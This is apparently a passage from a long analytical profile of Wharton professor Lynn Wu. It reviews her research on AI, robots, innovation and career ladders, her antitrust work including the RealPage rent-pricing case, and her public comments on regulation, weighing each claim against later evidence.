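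The overall benefit is much less clear. Wang and Wu calculate that a one-standard-deviation increase in both AI and the lean startup method goes with only about 0.1 more software products a year, at companies that average nine. The same increase in AI alone goes with 2.7 fewer products. They report that AI goes with 1.8 more products a year, a 20% increase, at startups that make heavy use of the lean method, but that figure is only what the combination adds to the separate effects. The results support complementarity, but they don't show that a typical software startup would gain much by adopting both.

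Keywords are also an imperfect measure, since a company that publicizes its AI may also be quick to register trademarks. To better isolate AI's effect on innovation, Wang and Wu used 3,231 provincial government policies that encouraged firms to adopt AI. These policies were not linked to more innovation at startups without AI, which supports this approach. However, one policy gave firms a tax deduction of 175% of their research spending in fields such as AI. Such a subsidy could fund new products directly, and startups without AI may not have qualified for it.

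Wang and Wu discuss generative AI when they explain why the combination should work, but their data end two years before ChatGPT appeared. Generative AI makes ideas and prototypes cheaper to produce. That could make market tests more valuable, because companies have more ideas to choose from, or it could change which combinations work.

### New chief executives and generative AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, CEO Turnover, and Exploration Orientation in Firm Innovation*, published in *Information Systems Research*, Lou, Xinyu Ma and Wu studied whether AI helps a company change direction under a new CEO. Using patents and job postings, they found that firms that had hired more people with AI skills were more successful at exploratory innovation after a change of CEO. They think these firms found it easier to direct resources to research and to make innovation central to their strategy.

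Lou, Ma and Wu (2023) found in a conference version, *Artificial Intelligence, CEO Turnover, and Directional Change in Firm Innovation*, that the effect came mainly from areas modestly different from the firm's earlier work rather than radically new ones. As in the drug study, AI seems to have helped most with work moderately different from what was already known. However, companies choose both their CEOs and their AI staff, so the effect may partly reflect boards that wanted change and invested in both.

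Wu has also begun to study generative AI. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* examines how a ban on AI-generated content at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, affected the questions people asked, the answers they contributed and the efficiency of those contributions. The ban followed the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Wu wrote the paper with Yuanhong Ma, Qinglai He and Xitong Li, and the business school HEC Paris issued it as a working paper. Another of her working papers is about ChatGPT and Reddit.

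## Government, legal and public roles since 2020

Since getting tenure in 2020, Wu has advised antitrust officials, worked as an expert in litigation and commented often on AI in the business press. As of late 2026 she is still a tenured associate professor, according to her Knowledge at Wharton profile. The dates below come from the March 2025 edition of her CV (Wu, 2025). The CV does not list the directorship, so it probably began later.

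| Role | Organization | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Digital fellow | Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI | Since 2020 |
| Academic fellow | Antitrust Division, US Department of Justice | 2023–2024 |
| Associate editor | *Management Science* and *MIS Quarterly* | Honors from both journals in 2023 |
| Director, embodied AI and robotics initiative | Mack Institute for Innovation Management, Wharton | Probably since 2025 or 2026 |

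Wu is a digital fellow at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs. In 2023, *Management Science* named her its best associate editor and *MIS Quarterly* recognized her service. These are the two academic journals she has published in most. She has also been an associate editor and a senior editor for ICIS, the conference that gave her badge study a prize.

Embodied AI is AI that acts in the physical world through robots and other machines. According to its page, the Mack Institute's Embodied AI and Robotics for Business Innovation initiative studies how firms redesign operations and jobs around these machines, and how they manage the risk of investments that take years to pay off. It holds conferences, works with companies and writes case studies. The only research on the page is two articles by Wu on robots, from 2021 and 2023.

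### Antitrust

In 2024, during or soon after her fellowship, Wu gave talks at the Antitrust Division's offices in Washington and San Francisco. She also spoke at the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces federal antitrust law. The Wharton School's faculty page now describes antitrust and policy as one of her three main research areas, but her March 2025 CV lists no article or working paper on the subject.

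The economic consultancy Fideres lists Wu as an affiliated academic expert. According to its page *Prof Lynn Wu*, she has been a retained expert in the RealPage litigation, which concerns software that landlords use to set rents, and in the litigation over Hewlett Packard Enterprise's merger with the networking equipment maker Juniper Networks. Fideres does not say which side retained her in either case.

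The RealPage litigation is about algorithmic collusion, in which pricing software keeps competitors' prices high even if the competitors never discuss prices. The Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) sets out how this allegedly worked. Landlords sent RealPage confidential data every day, including the rents in signed leases and future occupancy. The software combined the data and recommended rents to each landlord. When some landlords raised their rents, it nudged their competitors to do the same. RealPage also pushed landlords to let the software accept its recommendations automatically. RealPage estimated that it controlled at least 80% of the market for such software.

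A landlord can legally match rents advertised nearby. The government argues that the landlords and RealPage went further by agreeing to share confidential data and to use the software to align their prices. A proposed judgment of November 24, 2025 would stop competing landlords from exchanging such data through RealPage. It would also require the company to ensure that certain software features do not align landlords' prices.

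### Robot taxes and the career ladder

Wu often says in public, as in her research, that a technology benefits a firm when the firm changes how it works. In Wharton Magazine's *How to Be Smart About Artificial Intelligence* (2021), she called AI "a tool to study your business processes". Her example was an MBA admissions office, which could use AI to find hidden biases around gender, race or geography.

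In a mid-2023 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Wu opposed a tax on robots, which Bill Gates and Senator Bernie Sanders had supported. She attributed the job losses in her Canadian data to firms without robots, so she thought a tax on firms with robots would penalize the wrong firms.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because if competitors cut jobs when another firm buys robots, slowing robot purchases would also slow those cuts. Whether a tax would save jobs overall depends on the total effect across adopters and competitors, which the Canadian study did not estimate. Wu's later point in the interview, that firms have to keep up with competitors that adopt new technology, is a better argument against the tax. A country that taxed robots might lose business to countries that did not.

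Wu was more worried about the kinds of jobs that robots remove. Entry-level workers often accept low pay in the hope of promotion, first to middle-skill jobs and then to supervisory ones. Wu concluded that "the career ladder is broken" after her study found fewer jobs of both kinds at firms with robots.

She linked this to union drives at Amazon warehouses and Starbucks. If firms cannot offer promotion, she argued, workers will look for better pay and conditions in their current jobs, and unions could become a mainstay of society again. With Victoria Sevcenko, Olenka Kacperczyk and Sendil Ethiraj, Wu had written a 2022 review of research on how firms divide their gains between workers and shareholders. According to its abstract, however, union membership had declined in most major economies since the 1960s, and individual bargaining had greatly expanded the range of employment arrangements.

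Wu expected large language models to speed up the loss of middle-skill work. A senior person could now use ChatGPT for tasks that junior colleagues used to do, and she named programming and writing as fields at risk. She also expected new middle-skill jobs, such as prompt engineers, who write instructions for AI models, and robot technicians.

Her main concern was how quickly people could retrain. She said factories took 30 or 40 years to replace steam engines with electricity, long enough for many existing workers and managers to retire. This time she expected the change to take five to ten years, so people would have to switch occupations mid-career.

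### Where a robot's value comes from

In November 2023, Wu discussed robots again with Eric Bradlow, Wharton's vice dean of analytics, in an interview for Knowledge at Wharton. She said robotics was at least ten years behind AI because it lacked data. AI developers can take text, pictures and video from the internet, but a robot that works with people needs records of people and robots working together, which are expensive to collect. Companies can train a robot for one narrow task, whereas a human hand can handle objects of almost any shape.

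Wu also said about 90% of the value of adopting robots comes from studying the work process, deciding which parts to automate and improving how people and machines work together. She explained the figure with a standard calculation, in which a firm that maximizes profit keeps buying robots until the last dollar it spends on them brings in only one more dollar. At that point, robots should contribute to output in proportion to their share of costs. Wu said that in the Canadian data, their contribution was ten times as large. She credited one-tenth of it to the robots and the rest to better processes.

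In a hypothetical firm where robots make up 0.1% of costs, a 1% increase in robots should raise output by about 0.001%. If output instead rises by 0.01%, the other 0.009%, or 90% of the increase, needs another explanation. Process improvement is plausible and fits Wu's earlier work on complementarity. But the 90% is what remains after subtracting the robots' expected contribution, not a direct measurement of process improvement. It could also include spending on software and installation, or reflect that growing firms are more likely to buy robots.

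Wu warned firms against rushing to buy robots just because a competitor had. She said experienced employees know which steps a robot could do but should not, for example because a mistake might injure someone. She also thought employees' unwritten knowledge would protect them, since a machine can't learn from it.

On regulation, Wu said that the United States could not simply stop using AI because other countries would continue. She accepted that AI would cause harm, but wanted extensive evidence of it before any significant change in policy. She warned against acting on predictions, contrasting forecasts that robots would destroy 40% to 50% of jobs with her own findings.

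The main employment data in her study ended in 2015, and the journal article came out in 2021. If AI changes work within five to ten years, waiting for evidence of that quality could mean getting it after most of the change has happened.

In the November interview, Wu expected it to take "a decade or two" to see the real impact of generative AI, as it had with the internet. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier forecast, unless people have to retrain well before most of the impact arrives. She also thought the next ten years might be more about new uses for language models than technical advances, but the models have improved greatly since then.

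### Safety, concentration and the outlook for AI

In 2024, Wu and Sam Ransbotham published a Harvard Business Review article for managers about generative AI. According to Penn Today's *Can AI help your company innovate?*, the article explains how companies can innovate successfully with generative AI tools.

Wu explained her views on regulation more fully in The AI Summit New York's *AI Robotics Evolution* (2024), before speaking on a panel about robots, brain chips and artificial general intelligence that December. She argued that safety matters even more for robots than for purely digital AI, because robots share physical space with people. She called for safety standards, protection of the data that robots collect, and limits on the use of robots in sensitive areas such as policing and care. She also wanted clear rules on whether the manufacturer, operator or developer is liable when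 something goes wrong.

This is more specific than her request for evidence a year earlier, though she still warned that heavy regulation could stifle a young field. The two positions are compatible, because a regulator can set safety standards for a machine that might crush someone's hand without waiting for a study of its effect on employment. Wu appears to have made no public statement about whether people could lose control of advanced AI.

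She also discussed competition, the subject of her work at the Justice Department. A few companies dominate chips, cloud computing and the large models that most AI applications depend on. Wu argued that, as a result, better chips might not lower prices as quickly as people hoped. She supported the CHIPS Act, a US law that subsidizes domestic chip production, as a way to reduce dependence on a few suppliers.

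By January 2025 she was making this point more strongly, saying in Knowledge at Wharton's *AI in 2025* that AI was "never going to be that cheap" because the industry was so concentrated. Her more cautious statement from October is easier to defend, because concentration can keep prices well above costs but does not stop prices from falling when costs fall.

She also expected developers to run short of human-made data, and said that, with the techniques then available, training on machine-generated data made models worse. She advised users to rely on AI most in subjects they already knew well, because beginners cannot easily spot a plausible falsehood.

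Wu thought AI's most promising use for companies was prototyping, since a team can now generate ten versions of an advertisement instead of making one by hand. She estimated that about 80% of innovation is incremental and 20% radical. She thought AI was good at the first kind but its role in the second was unclear, and she wanted firms to protect radical innovation.

A few months later she sounded more certain, calling AI's weakness at radically new ideas "a fundamental limitation" in Brody's (2025) article *This Is How Close AI Is to Coming Up With the Next Viral Product*. Brody supports this with a survey of 331 companies and an analysis of more than 2,000 public companies. These figures match Wu's 2020 study with Hitt and Lou, which measured data analytics, not generative AI, and used a survey from 2008, so its data cannot show what today's models are unable to do.

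The article also says that companies using AI to combine existing ideas were 3% to 7% more productive, which is easy to misunderstand in the same way. Wu advises in the article that a company needs something its competitors lack, such as its own data, because they can use the same AI tools. This advice applies whatever the limits of AI turn out to be.

In *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Turbocharging Innovation*, a research proposal for the Mack Institute, Wu stated that some firms are very successful at innovating with AI "while the majority fails", and she proposed to find out why. She presented the majority's failure as a premise rather than a finding.

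In a December 2025 podcast, according to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, Wu said that investment in AI had some features of a bubble but was still a vital phase in the technology's development. The spending builds infrastructure and can later benefit other industries. In her most recent podcast, in April 2026, according to the same publication, she discussed how AI was changing blue-collar jobs and creating new opportunities for human judgment, adaptability and problem-solving. The emphasis is more hopeful than in 2023, but a one-sentence summary is not enough to show that she had changed her mind about the career ladder.

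### Evidence from 2026

Some of the best evidence on the career ladder comes from a study by another Wharton professor, Pinar Yildirim, and three co-authors. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, measured the "career value" of an occupation, which is the lifetime earnings that a person in it can expect, including earnings from later jobs. In simplified form,

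$$V_o = w_o + \beta \sum_k p_{ok} V_k$$

Here $w_o$ is the current wage in occupation *o*, $p_{ok}$ is the chance of being in occupation *k* in the next period, and $\beta$ gives less weight to later earnings. A job with modest pay and good chances of promotion can therefore be worth more than a better-paid job without them.

The researchers traced career paths in more than 18 million US résumés from 2000 to 2017 and combined this with official wage data. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. To separate the effect of robots from other local changes, they used the spread of robots in Europe, which reflects advances in the technology but should not otherwise affect American careers.

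One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered expected lifetime earnings in an area by about 1.5%, or $3,360. About two-thirds of the loss came from lower wages and one-third from fewer moves into better-paid occupations. A version of the working paper, *Career Values and Labor Market Shocks* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), puts the total loss at 1.3% and attributes just over a third of it to career paths.

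This supports Wu's warning about promotion. Yildirim told Knowledge at Wharton in June 2026 that the career ladder often has a "missing middle rung", with fewer moves from junior jobs into supervision and management. But Wu had worried about entry-level workers, while in the American study people with six to 20 years of experience lost the most. A college degree also gave little protection, whereas in Canada the firms with robots had hired more graduates. The American study covers whole areas, including firms without robots, which may explain some of the difference.

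The study by Petrova and colleagues also complicates Wu's reassuring claims in 2023 that looms had not put the Luddites out of work and that Excel had not replaced accountants. It cites research on 19th-century shoemakers, whose lifetime earnings fell when machines took over their craft. Their children's prospects worsened too. New jobs may not go to the people who lost the old ones, which is the problem Wu raised when she talked about retraining.

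Petrova and her co-authors share Wu's doubts about protecting existing jobs. They argue, for example, that requiring a human attendant in every driverless taxi would create a job with no future. They prefer apprenticeships and retraining, and think help should reach workers who have kept their jobs but lost their chances of promotion.

Their data on robots end in 2016 and so cannot be used to test Wu's forecasts about generative AI. In February 2026, they wrote that the evidence did not yet show that AI had caused major disruption in the labor market, although a loss of early-career jobs could damage career ladders. The five to ten years covered by Wu's forecasts will end between 2028 and 2033.

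It is also too early to judge Wu's claim that robotics is at least ten years behind AI. If the standard is ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, her claim implies that a comparably versatile robot will not arrive before about 2032. Robotics has advanced since Wu spoke. Penn Today's *Helping robotic arms solve problems using tools* (2026) describes VLMgineer, a system from engineers at Wu's university that designs and adapts tools for robot arms. VLMgineer uses an AI model trained largely on images and text, so it can benefit from progress in digital AI without needing as much robot data.

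According to WHYY's *The rise of personal robots* (2026), a humanoid robot for household chores, called Neo, was on sale for $20,000 in August 2026, but the broadcaster questioned whether such robots were ready. Neo's sale does not show that it can handle the variety of objects in an ordinary home, which Wu said robots could not do.
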